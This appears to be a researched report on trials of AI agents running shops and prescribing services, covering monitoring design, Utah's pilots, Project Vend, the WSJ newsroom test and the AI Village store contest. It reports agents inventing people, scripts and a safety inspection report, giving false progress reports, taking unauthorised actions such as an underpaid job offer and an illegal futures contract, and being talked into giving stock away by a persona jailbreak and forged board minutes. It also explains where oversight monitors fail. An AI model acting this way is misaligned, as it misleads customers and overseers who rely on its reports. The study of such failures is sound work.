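Monitoring covers actions that nobody thought to require approval for. According to its August 2025 safety report, Andon Labs had staff read almost every customer conversation, which was feasible with seven machines. The company used language models to monitor the agents' reasoning, tool requests and messages to one another, because staff could not read all of those as well.

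Oversight agents monitored the vending agents in real time and reported clear misconduct or harmful content. To save money, each oversight agent saw only a short window of messages. The windows overlapped so that an important exchange would not be split between two of them. The company also periodically exported the agents' history in overlapping chunks, each long enough to fill a reasoning model's context window, and had the model search them for misbehaviour.

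The report doesn't give window sizes, but if, for example, each window held 20 messages and shared five with the next, any six consecutive messages would appear together in at least one window. The monitor would read about a third more text than it would without the overlap.

The overlap doesn't help when the relevant facts are far apart. Suppose a customer of the office shop pays for a case of lemonade on Monday, and the agent forgets to order it. On Thursday the customer asks where it is, and the agent replies that the supplier shipped it on Tuesday. A monitor reading Thursday's window finds a polite question and a plausible answer. To recognize the answer as false, it would need to know that the agent placed no order with the supplier on any day that week.

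A chunk covering the whole week would contain the evidence, but the model reading it would have to detect that a message was missing. Checking the order records would settle the matter immediately, so read-only access to the accounts may help a monitor more than a longer window. Andon Labs acknowledges that its real-time monitors often can't tell whether an agent is telling the truth.

Later analysis can find such a falsehood, but only after the customer has relied on it. In the App Store trial, staff checked on the agent once a day, but the agent built and submitted the app in only 45 minutes. Nobody noticed the invented phone number until a later round of review. Kapoor and colleagues now plan to monitor their agents more actively, and suggest using a separate agent to review their actions continuously. They cite AI Village, a project that gives several agents open-ended goals, in which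 agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. A monitor that reviews short stretches of activity should easily catch a burst of emails, but it would recognise an invented phone number only if the operator had given it the real one.

To give its reviewers more to read, Andon Labs also sends each agent a scheduled message every day with instructions to reflect on its goals and actions. It instructs reasoning models to summarize their reasoning as well. These summaries are useful for review but may be incomplete.

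False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 messages a day, one of which is a serious problem. If the monitor catches 80% of serious problems but also flags 2% of harmless messages, it will raise about 20 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in 26 will be real. The operator can let the most serious kinds of alarm pause a tool immediately and have a person review the rest once a day.

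### Stopping the run and repairing the damage

The stopping rule lists the events that pause or end the run. For the office shop, these could be a broken hard limit, a total loss of $700, or an outsider's complaint that nobody has resolved within a day. The list should also include a failure of the monitor, which is easy to miss because a crashed monitor looks just like one with nothing to report. The operator can check for this by planting a test message each day that a working monitor should flag.

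Pausing one tool is often enough. If the agent is issuing bad refunds, the shop can keep selling drinks while a person handles refunds. Stopping the whole agent takes more preparation, because some customers will have paid for goods that haven't arrived. Someone has to know which orders are open and have the authority to complete or cancel them.

A repair plan names the person who will fix mistakes and sets aside money for doing so. In the case of the missing lemonade, that person refunds the customer and explains that the delivery message was false. They also correct the agent's notes, which might otherwise lead it to repeat the claim, and search the log for other customers who received similar messages.

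### Utah's acne-prescription pilot

When early failures would do little harm, an operator can give the agent more freedom as evidence accumulates. Utah has applied this idea to medical prescribing. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive specific rules for a company that wants to test an AI service. According to the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*, outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public health experience examine each proposal. The company also supplies a demonstration version, which the office tests and tries to break before patients use the real one.

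In October 2026, the state began a pilot in which an AI system made by Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. The system chooses from a short list of topical treatments, meaning ones that patients apply to the skin. As Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports, there are three stages of physician review:

| Stage | Patients | Physician's role |
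|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| 2 | Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | Reviews a weekly sample |

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage slightly differently, as covering roughly the next 500 patients, which would end it at about the 600th. According to the article, patients with mild to moderate acne pay $4.99 for a subscription, give their medical history and upload photos of their face in different lighting. The system analyses the photos and recommends a treatment, and patients then check in every week. A human clinician takes over if a patient doesn't improve or needs a medicine that isn't topical.

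The list of treatments limits the agent in the same way as a narrow tool permission. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Utah's agreement with Nolla, lasts 12 months and covers only the services in the company's proposal. All parties have to sign any change to the proposal, so the company can't add a stronger medicine on its own, even if the first hundred cases go well.

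### What 100 and 500 clean cases support

If the first 100 cases are all clean, the zero-failure bound puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3%. After 500 clean cases, the limit is about 0.6%. In the first stage, a case should count as clean only if the physician approved the system's recommendation unchanged and no harm followed. A bad prescription is still a system failure if the physician corrects it before the patient gets it.

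The bound also depends on several assumptions that may not hold:

- The cases are independent and resemble those to come. If the system misreads photos of dark skin, its failures will fall on one group of patients. If only 20 of the first 500 patients belong to that group, the upper limit for them is about 14%, even though the limit for all patients is 0.6%.
- The system stays the same and reviewers notice every failure. An update after the 300th patient would restart the count and leave a limit of 1.5% after the 500th. Reviewers who noticed only 80% of failures would raise the limit to 0.75%. A physician who has just approved 90 sensible recommendations may read the next one less carefully.
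- Any harm has had time to appear. A patient who started treatment yesterday can't yet count as a clean case.

Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If all of them had been clean and exactly like live cases, they would support a limit of 0.03%. But patients who take their own photos and describe their own medical history may supply worse information than the test cases contained, so the test cases shouldn't simply be added to the live total.

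The bound can also help an operator decide how large the next stage should be. If a stage ends with n clean cases and the next one has m cases, a failure rate at the upper limit would produce about

(3/n) × m = 3m/n

failures in the next stage. For Nolla, n is 100 and m is 400, so the second stage could plausibly contain 12 bad prescriptions, each issued before a physician sees it. That may be acceptable if a typical failure is a cream that irritates the skin and the patient can stop using it. It would be far too many if a typical failure put someone in hospital. The pilot can move on after only 100 cases because its treatments are relatively mild.

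Problems can take weeks to show up in the third stage's weekly sample. Suppose the system issues 200 prescriptions a week, 1% of them are wrong, and a physician reviews 20 of the 200. A week's sample then has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of containing at least one error. On average, the first error would turn up after five or six weeks, by which time the system would have issued about 11 wrong prescriptions. Reviewing 60 a week would raise the weekly chance to about 45%. The physician would also be more likely to catch errors by always including cases with poor photos or a reported reaction, and the patients' weekly check-ins may reveal some errors sooner.

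### The earlier prescription-renewal pilot

The acne pilot is too new to have produced results. Utah began a similar pilot with the company Doctronic in January 2026. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure. The system checks the patient's identity, a photo of the pill bottle or its label, and a database that may show a more recent prescription. It then asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. Conflicting or complicated cases go to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can also request a physician's review.

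Physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals before they reach the pharmacy and the next 1,000 patients' afterwards. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. If the first 250 cases were all clean, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1.2%, so the second stage could plausibly contain 12 failures, the same number as in the acne pilot. The list of drugs includes blood thinners such as apixaban, and a mistake with one of these can be much more serious than one with an acne cream. However, a clinician has already prescribed the drug to that patient, and the system can't change the treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

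Each month, Doctronic must report how many requests its system accepted and denied, and how often physicians agreed with each kind of decision. The figures on denials matter because a system that refused every difficult request could have an excellent record on the ones it accepted and still leave many patients without their medicine.

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state to object to the pilot, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) records that the board feared the system would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight and wanted the pilot suspended. The state refused, because a physician was still reviewing every renewal in advance. That is a good answer for the first stage, but it doesn't settle whether the second would be safe. The state also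 promised that the system would have to show consistent safety before moving to the next stage, and said that it could change or cancel the pilot if safety benchmarks weren't met. The office's director, Zach Boyd, told KSL that board members had helped develop the acne pilot.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had analysed the cases where its system and the physicians disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team had found possible weaknesses under deliberate attack, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the service benefited patients.

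These results are encouraging, but the evidence is weak. The pilot was still in its first stage, so the absence of serious incidents reflects the physicians' work as well as the system's. The update also omits the number of patients, which is needed to calculate an upper limit on the rate of serious incidents. The disagreements are more informative about the system itself, but the ratings came from the company that makes it.

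Doctronic's proposal lists measures such as the rate of agreement with physicians but sets no pass mark for any of them. A stricter version could require 250 consecutive patients with no serious disagreements and no more than five minor ones. It could also return the system to advance approval after any serious error.

Both agreements provide for mistakes that the safeguards miss. Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the state, and must report any complaint or harm it learns of. Nolla can't use its terms of service to exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by its system. It may still be unclear who has to pay. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello says courts have not yet decided whether a company like Doctronic bears the responsibility that a prescribing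 doctor normally would. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

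## Running a small office shop: Project Vend

Utah set out the stages of review for its pilots before the first patient took part. Anthropic and Andon Labs worked much more loosely in Project Vend and kept changing the agent while it ran the shop. The trial therefore shows in detail how the agent lost money, but the reasons it later stopped losing money are much less certain.

### The first phase

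Andon Labs wanted to put a vending machine in front of real customers, but expected vandals to damage one in a public place. In Latent Space's *Reality*, an interview with the company's founders, Lukas Petersson says they took the idea to Anthropic, which was already buying their evaluations. The shop's customers were Anthropic employees, who, according to Anthropic, tried to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could talk to it.

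The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 for about a month in the first half of 2025. Under its instructions, it owned a vending machine and had to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. It was not to order far more than would fit in the machine, which held about ten items per slot, and the storeroom, which held about 30 of each product. Andon Labs' staff would restock or inspect the machine for an hourly fee and answer questions for free. Anthropic also told the agent that it could sell more than snacks. The published instructions leave the hourly fee and the opening balance blank, so outsiders can't work out what share of the shop's money was spent on restocking and inspections.

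Andon Labs posed as the wholesalers and answered the agent's emails to them, so the results are mainly about how the agent treated customers and handled money.

The agent did some of the work well. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. It adopted another employee's suggestion to sell special items by advance order. It also refused orders for sensitive goods and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

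The agent was much worse at making money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink; the six-pack costs $15 online. The agent replied that it would keep the request in mind for future stock decisions, passing up a profit of up to $85. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a type of mandarin. It kept charging $3.00 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the same drink was free in the staff fridge next to the shop.

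Buying a large batch of metal cubes caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. An employee had jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others then wanted metal cubes too. The agent quoted prices without looking up what the cubes would cost, and sold them for less than it paid.

The agent also offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount. One employee objected that 99% of its customers were Anthropic employees, which made the discount a price cut for almost everyone. On a can of lemonade that costs $1.40 and sells for $2.50, a 25% discount reduces the margin from $1.10 to about $0.48. The shop would have to sell 2.3 times as many cans to earn the same profit.

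The agent called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would abolish discount codes. It could evidently follow the argument, but within days it was issuing codes again. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to grant customers' requests, and also found that the agent had trouble learning and remembering. Either problem could explain why the discounts returned, but they need different fixes. A written pricing policy that the agent sees every day might fix a memory problem, but an agent that is too eager to please might read the policy and still make an exception.

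One mistake put customers' money at risk instead of the shop's. For a time, the agent told customers to pay through the payment app Venmo, using an account it had made up. If a stranger had owned an account with that name, the payments could have gone to them.

Anthropic, which makes the model, concluded that it would not hire the agent to run a shop, but predicted that better tools and models could fix most of the failures. The second phase tested that prediction.

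### The agent that claimed to be a person

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, the agent referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. The company had no such employee. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in The Simpsons. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and the agent then tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security staff.

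The episode ended when the agent worked out that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting with security that never took place, in which it learned that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a person. It gave this explanation to the puzzled employees and went back to running the shop.

Anthropic does not know what set the episode off or why it stopped. The instructions described email, but the agent was using Slack, and this mismatch may have contributed. A single episode is weak evidence of how often a shop agent would do this, and the model is now old.

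The episode shows that something an agent makes up can persist after the conversation in which it started. An agent that relies on its notes can't easily tell a meeting it invented from one it attended. The staged setup limited the harm, since an agent with a working email account could have alarmed a real security team or dismissed a real supplier.

### Seven machines and a fictional pricing team

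By August 2025, Andon Labs had machines in the offices of several AI companies and related firms and had tried six models. Seven machines had made just over $14,000 in total sales, about $2,000 per machine or roughly $28 for each of the 500 or so users. Andon Labs reported that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in.

These findings are not fully independent of Project Vend. Andon Labs built both tests, and the agents in its examples use the name "Vendings and Stuff", which the agent in Anthropic's office had chosen.

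The worst example of poor judgment was a "Happy Hour" in which an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 sold everything for $1, including special orders. One customer added a Tesla Cybertruck to an order. When someone asked whether the shop could afford the promotion, the agent calculated that the goods would cost about $493,345 and bring in $40. It asked Andon Labs for advice and then cancelled orders. During the same promotion, the customer who had bought $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 got the agent to take the $1,000 out of the credit, so the shop would have received nothing.

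A customer had also persuaded this agent to begin every message with scores for "trust" and "business". Andon Labs thought the agent paid far more attention to raising these scores than to profit, which was the operator's measure of success.

The invented facts are more worrying as evidence about safety. An agent running GPT-5 told Andon Labs that it used a script to log in to the company's Amazon account and fill a shopping cart, but no such script existed. When asked for details, the agent made up a name and a list of inputs for the script. An employee then accused it of lying and mentioned that the company might replace the model or shut the system down. The agent offered to stop preparing carts but did not admit that it had never been able to prepare them.

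Another agent, running the small OpenAI model gpt-oss-20b, said that a pricing and finance team reviewed its prices. When Petersson asked for names, it gave four. In its logged reasoning, the model noted that it had no names to give and should not fabricate real ones, then chose four that sounded plausible, so the answer was not a mistaken memory.

The same model made up a monthly safety inspection report for a vending machine after reasoning that it did not have the file. The report gave a date, found no fire hazards and mentioned worn hinges that someone had repaired. This is the most serious of the three inventions, because a person could rely on it when deciding whether an electrical appliance is safe. It also cost the shop nothing, so it would never have shown up in the accounts.

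Practically all the deception Andon Labs saw was of this kind, in which an agent made something up to satisfy the person asking. It saw no agent resist maintenance or shutdown, or try to collect sensitive information from customers. At most sites, though, people tried to trick the agent several times a day, and Andon Labs accepts that this made the trials less realistic. The incidents show what can go wrong, but a shop with ordinary customers would probably see fewer of them.

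### New tools and a manager

Anthropic published its account of the second phase in December 2025. By then it had changed most parts of the agent:

| Change | What it added | Problem in the first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then Sonnet 4.5 | Poor judgment in general |
| Purchase records | The price paid for each item, always visible | Sales below cost |
| Customer records | A database of customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries | Poor memory of earlier dealings |
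| Required checks | Research on cost and delivery time before a quote | Low prices and hasty promises |
| Payment links | Payment before the agent orders the goods | Customers who might not pay |
| Manager | A second agent that sets targets and approves financial decisions | Discounts and gifts |
| Merchandise agent | A third agent that designs and orders T-shirts, hats and similar items | One agent doing every job |

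The business also added a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. As before, Anthropic did not train a model specially for shopkeeping, and it added no new defences against manipulation. The agent still had no means of paying suppliers, so a person had to approve every purchase.

As the phase went on, the shop mostly stopped having weeks with a loss. It still could not reliably profit from its most popular products, and Anthropic joked that such a business might not be ready to expand abroad. Anthropic does not report how much the models cost to run or how many hours people spent helping.

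### Discounts replaced by refunds

Anthropic introduced the manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, largely to stop the first agent giving money away. The manager set targets such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. It succeeded by one measure, as the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items fell by half.

But refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many.

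Whether the shop came out ahead depends on figures that Anthropic did not publish. Suppose it had been granting 100 discounts of 25% on $10 items, along with ten refunds and ten store credits of $10 each. If every refund and credit costs the shop its full value, it gives up

$250 + $100 + $100 = $450.

After the changes, it grants 20 discounts, 30 refunds and 20 credits, and gives up

$50 + $300 + $200 = $550.

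The shop is $100 worse off, even though its discounts have fallen by 80%. If it had started with 200 discounts, the total would have dropped from $700 to $600. The changes in refunds and credits are also measured by number rather than as a share of sales, so a shop that expands to new cities will issue more refunds even if it becomes no more generous. Some of the refunds were presumably fair. Anthropic itself thinks the business may have started to make money in spite of the manager.

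The manager was a weak check partly because it ran on the same underlying model as the agent it supervised and shared many of its blind spots. In one message it congratulated the agent on its revenue and compared the quarter's takings of $2,649.20 with a target of $15,000, but miscalculated the gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. The two agents also sometimes spent the night exchanging increasingly ecstatic messages about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic stopped this with firmer instructions.

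An operator who wants a second opinion on refunds could use a person, a fixed rule or at least a different model. The merchandise agent worked better than the manager. Anthropic credits the clear division of work, which let the first agent concentrate on food and drink.

### The onion contract and the $10 wage

Two incidents in the second phase would have looked harmless or even profitable in the accounts. In the first, an engineer asked whether the shop would agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. The manager was enthusiastic and proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The customer would buy the onions elsewhere in January, and one side would pay the other the difference between the market price and $0.65 a pound.

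If onions cost $0.80 in January, the shop would pay the customer 400 × $0.15 = $60. If they cost $0.50, the customer would pay the shop $60. The shop would never handle an onion, so the contract was in effect a bet on their price. The Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts. Neither agent had objected before another employee told them about the law. The manager then cancelled the plan.

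If nobody had stepped in and the price had fallen, the books would have shown $60 of extra income. A hard limit on illegal contracts would have caught the problem only if whoever checked it knew this obscure law. A more practical limit would allow the agent to make contracts only to sell goods it has or can order, and would send any other contract to a person.

In the second incident, an employee reported seeing people take items from the fridge without paying. The agent asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although it had no way of knowing who they were. It then tried to hire the employee as a security officer at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the offer was well below California's minimum wage. When another employee pointed this out, the agent replied that the manager would have had to approve it anyway.

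Underpaying a guard lowers costs, so an agent judged on profit would score better if someone accepted the offer. Accusing the wrong person of theft would not reduce the shop's profit at first, but it could do that person real harm. Both plans failed only because a colleague happened to read the channel and object. The agent's reply was not very reassuring, since the manager approved most of what reached it.

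A staff vote showed that the agent could also change its view of who was in charge. Employees were choosing a name for the manager, and one claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had voted for a particular suggestion. The agent believed this, then confused naming the manager with electing one and announced that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive. The people running the trial had to take back control.

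### The Wall Street Journal newsroom test

After months of trying to trick the agent, Anthropic's employees were losing interest, so the company offered the shop to the *Wall Street Journal*. Its reporters tested both versions over about three weeks, starting in mid-November 2025. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Stern, 2025) describes the result, and the Greek newspaper To Vima republished the full article. The machine was a cabinet with a fridge, a touchscreen and no locks. Stern stocked it by hand and recorded what was in it.

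The first version ran on Sonnet 3.7. It kept to its rules while only a handful of people were in the Slack channel, but its resistance weakened after nearly 70 journalists joined. One reporter spent more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a free-for-all that was meant to last a day. A colleague then told it that charging for goods broke a made-up company rule, which he presented as real, and it set every price to zero. Around the same time, it approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. It also told an employee that it had left cash for her beside the machine.

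After a week, the second version took over, with Sonnet 4.5 and the manager. For a while it rejected requests for lower prices and special stock. Then the reporter from the Soviet episode produced a forged document that described the business as a company whose mission included fun for the newsroom. She added minutes of an invented board meeting that suspended the manager's powers and all sales for profit. The first agent passed these on to the manager, which eventually accepted them, and everything was free again.

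PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that the whole test lost more than $1,000. In Stern's account, however, the shop had lost that much under the first version. The newsroom later returned the PlayStation, which may be why Stern's headline puts the loss at hundreds of dollars. The test therefore gives no separate figure for the second version's loss.

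Both versions ended up giving the stock away, but the comparison between them is weak because each had only one run and the journalists had a week of practice before they met the second. The reporter may have used forged company papers in the second attack because the newer version was harder to fool, or simply because they enjoyed making them. The test does show that adding a manager didn't solve the problem of false authority, because the forged papers targeted the manager's own powers.

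Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent lost track of its goals and rules more easily because its context window had filled up. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the trial, added that the model had fewer safeguards than the public versions of Claude. Neither explanation fully accounts for the forged minutes, because even an agent with a perfect memory and strong safeguards would need a way to check whether a document is genuine, such as asking a named person at Andon Labs.

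### What caused the improvement

Anthropic acknowledges that there is no clear boundary between the two phases and that it kept adjusting the agent throughout. The model, tools, instructions, sites and customers all changed within months of each other, so nobody can say how much each change contributed to the improvement, though the evidence is better for some than for others.

The evidence is strongest for the required checks and the purchase records. The first agent sold metal cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without knowing their cost, and these changes showed the agent the cost. Anthropic counts the checks among its most effective changes and reports that they tended to raise prices and lengthen promised delivery times. These more realistic quotes are what the checks should produce if they work.

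The newer models probably helped too, but they were not enough on their own. Claude Sonnet 4, the first model Anthropic used in the second phase, offered a Cybertruck for $1. The case that the manager helped is the weakest, since it replaced discounts with other kinds of generosity. Anthropic also attributes the fall in discounts partly to better instructions, so the manager may not deserve all the credit for it.

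Anthropic says the shop's results improved partly because employees grew tired of pressing the agent for deals. The newsroom test supports this, because a similar agent with the same kind of manager was soon giving everything away when new people set out to trick it. The shop's profits therefore don't necessarily show that the agent had become harder to cheat.

Some of the profit also had little to do with the agents. Tungsten cubes became much easier to sell at a profit after Andon Labs bought a laser machine and began engraving them itself. People still stocked the shelves and got the agents out of awkward deals.

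Anthropic could still separate some of these causes by replaying customers' requests from the first phase. It could give them to the old model with the new tools and to the new model with the old tools, then count how many quotes fell below cost. A replay can't show whether customers would have accepted a higher price, but a quote below cost is visible in the agent's first reply.

### Could a person do better?

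In June 2026, Petersson said he did not think humans could do much better at running the vending machine in Anthropic's office. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the remark without sales or profit figures to support it.

Ten months earlier, Petersson's co-founder Axel Backlund had said nearly the opposite about the simulated version. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, he said that any adult could run such a business and that the models could not. Both statements could be true, since models improved quickly in between, but the published record of the real shop doesn't settle whether they are. In August 2025, no machine had made a meaningful profit. In December, weeks with a loss had become rare, but the agents still needed a lot of human support. For Petersson's claim to hold, the shop would have had to improve a good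 deal more over the next six months, and the accounts for those months are not public.

Andon Labs has published a direct comparison with a person only for its original simulation, Vending-Bench. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reproduces the table, in which the person finished with $844.05 from a starting balance of $500 and the model Grok 4 averaged $4,694.15. The human figure comes from one run, so it might reflect an unlucky start or a player who did not try very hard. For the harder Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would finish well ahead of every model. Neither comparison covers a real shop, where a customer might present forged board minutes.

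Backlund said that a simple program could run a vending machine fairly well by tracking what sells and reordering it. He added that a machine in a good location gets customers even when it is managed badly. So even if people could hardly do better than the agent, a fixed rule might do nearly as well as either.

The purchasing agent that Fortune's staff tried to trick also had the real job of buying supplies for the conference where Petersson spoke. According to Lichtenberg, it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they were not, and then ordered everything the night before. Petersson accepted that the agent does well with a single task but struggles with many at once, as it would have to handle in a shop with many customers.

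Andon Labs also has a commercial reason to be optimistic. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that in September it began offering its system for running businesses to other organisations, while the balance of its own staffed store had fallen from $100,000 to $60,000. The claim is still plausible for the routine part of the job, choosing snacks and reordering them for customers who behave. Supporting it for the whole job would require weekly accounts from one machine that an agent, a person and a fixed rule take turns to run, with model use and human help counted as costs.

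## Online stores and app publishing on other companies' platforms

Anthropic and Andon Labs controlled almost everything around their office shop, including who answered the agent's emails to wholesalers. An operator whose agent works through another company's platform has far less control. The platform's owner decides who can open an account, what information its forms require, how long a review takes and when to suspend an account, and can change any of this during a trial.

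Most platforms expect a person to be responsible for each account. AI Digest, which runs AI Village, gave its agents a staff member's details for identity checks, so that person could be held accountable for what the agents did on those accounts. A platform can also block an agent that its operator wants to keep running. According to AI Digest, Twitter suspended an agent running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, after the agent accidentally posted its own password while asking for technical help.

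Live trials also differ from simulations in how long the agent has to wait. *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) simulates an online clothing store in which time advances only as the agent acts. An agent publishing a real app must wait for Apple's reviewers, however long they take, and the operator pays for it to keep checking on them. However, a real platform supplies records of sales and decisions that neither the agent nor the operator wrote. The first contest between agent-run stores would have been very hard to judge without such records.

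### The AI Village store contest

On 26 June 2025, AI Digest gave four agents a new goal: "Create your own merch store. Whichever agent's store makes the most profit wins!" Each agent had its own computer, internet access and a place in a group chat. The contest lasted about three weeks, and the agents ran for roughly two hours each weekday.

All four agents ended up selling through Printful, a company that prints a shirt or sticker only after someone orders it, so they needed no stock. Printful also refuses prices below its own cost. When Gemini later tried to set a price that low, the button to continue stopped working, and the agent reported a bug. Nothing in the office shop blocked sales at a loss in this way.

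AI Digest's founder, Adam Binksmith, checked the Printful accounts at the end. AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) gives the results. The table adds the profit margin and what each agent believed about its orders.

| Agent | Revenue | Profit | Margin | Orders | Orders the agent thought it had |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | $564 | $126 | 22% | 24 | Far more |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | $198 | $68 | 34% | 8 | 8 |
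| o3 | $111 | $39 | 35% | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $106 | $22 | 21% | 4 | Apparently none |

The four stores made a combined profit of $255 on sales of $979, not counting the cost of running the models or the time people spent helping. At $30 an hour, eight and a half hours of help would have cancelled that profit.

The agents had human help. Viewers solved CAPTCHAs for the two Claude agents, according to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*. Opus spent more than 75 minutes trying to create its store before a viewer explained that its chosen name was too long. Gemini blamed its slow progress on a series of software faults, most of which were its own misclicks. Two staff members eventually diagnosed the problem and restarted its computer.

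Viewers also interfered by filling the chat with invented market news, including a surge in squirrel merchandise and a presidential subsidy for Japanese bears. Gemini dropped its planned design and drew a bear. AI Digest then closed the chat to viewers to see what the agents would do without outside advice, so the contest took place under two sets of conditions.

### What the agents said about their stores

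Opus promoted its store with more than 25 articles on a website that lets anyone publish without confirming an email address. Several described a "mystery discount" of 38.5%. The agent running o3 went through Opus's checkout, found no discount and published an article saying so. Opus then presented the rebuttal as part of the mystery. A customer who bought a shirt because of the discount would have paid full price, and the sale would have counted towards the profit with which Opus won.

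Sonnet falsely reported that it had sent promotional emails and set up pages for its store on Instagram and Google, until a fan wrote to point out that none of this had happened. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* treats such claims as self-serving falsehoods but not necessarily lies, because the agents' recorded reasoning showed no intention to deceive. The distinction matters more to someone trying to fix the model than to an operator deciding whether to believe a progress report.

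Some of these errors appear in later accounts of the contest. AI Digest's website has a summary written by a Claude model, with a warning that it may contain mistakes. It lists 40 orders for Opus and no sales for o3, and states that Gemini never listed a product. Printful's records contradict all three statements. In its own account, published by AI Digest as *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, Gemini described racing to list its shirt with a day to go. A human editor added that Gemini's store had opened 13 days before the end of the contest and that the shirt had been listed five days before the end. If AI Digest had judged the contest from what the agents wrote, it would have credited neither o3 nor Gemini with any sales.

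Printful's records could not show whether customers were happy. Soon after the contest, buyers pointed out that many of the shirts came in only one size, because the agents had not realised they had to select each size separately. One person had bought an extra-small shirt that didn't fit, since the store offered no other size. Opus tried to fix the sizes on one of its shirts and left it available only in 5XL.

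### Strangers and followers

Sales figures like these can reflect either an agent's skill at running a shop or the size of the experiment's audience. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, acknowledges that viewers were often the agents' audience and customers. AI Digest has not published a breakdown of the 44 orders. If three quarters came from followers, for example, the four stores together made 11 sales to the public in three weeks. In Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*, the host, who followed the experiment, told listeners of a plan to negotiate publicly with one of the agents for a licence for the podcast's merchandise.

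The project's charity campaigns suggest that an audience can contribute a lot to agents' results. In 2025, the agents raised about $2,000. A year later, much more capable agents raised $510, a drop that Tekofsky, in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes mainly to fewer people following. Donors and shoppers have different motives, so the effect on a store may be smaller. But judging the models by the two totals would have made the older ones look better.

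An owner who publicises an experiment can create the same effect. In *I gave my AI agent $50*, a hobbyist describes an agent that offered a free pack of AI prompts online, with the option to pay. The pack had 43 downloads and one paying customer on its first day. The owner then wrote a Reddit post that drew more than 200,000 views, and downloads rose to 156. This is one person's account of a tiny business, but a count of interventions would probably miss this kind of help, because the owner did most of the shop's marketing without touching the shop itself.

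Anthropic's *Project Deal* tested real trade without involving the public. Claude agents haggled over employees' belongings, from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls, and the employees then exchanged the goods. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Because Anthropic had given each participant's agent $100 to spend, the trial provides evidence about negotiation among willing colleagues but little evidence about finding customers.

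An operator can separate followers from other buyers by giving followers their own link to the store and asking every buyer at checkout how they heard of it. Keeping the experiment quiet until it ends works better, though it raises questions of consent. After the contest, o3 began writing a program to record where its visitors came from, which an evaluator needed to know, but it spent the session fixing mismatched brackets.

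### Seven models and no customers

A trial reported in September 2026 gave agents more freedom and no ready-made audience. Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models a Mac mini, a bank account containing $300, an email inbox and a Stripe payment account. The agents had 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None of them earned any money from a real customer, according to Build Fast with AI (2026). AI Daily Digest (2026) reports total spending of about $3,200, including about $2,800 to run the models.

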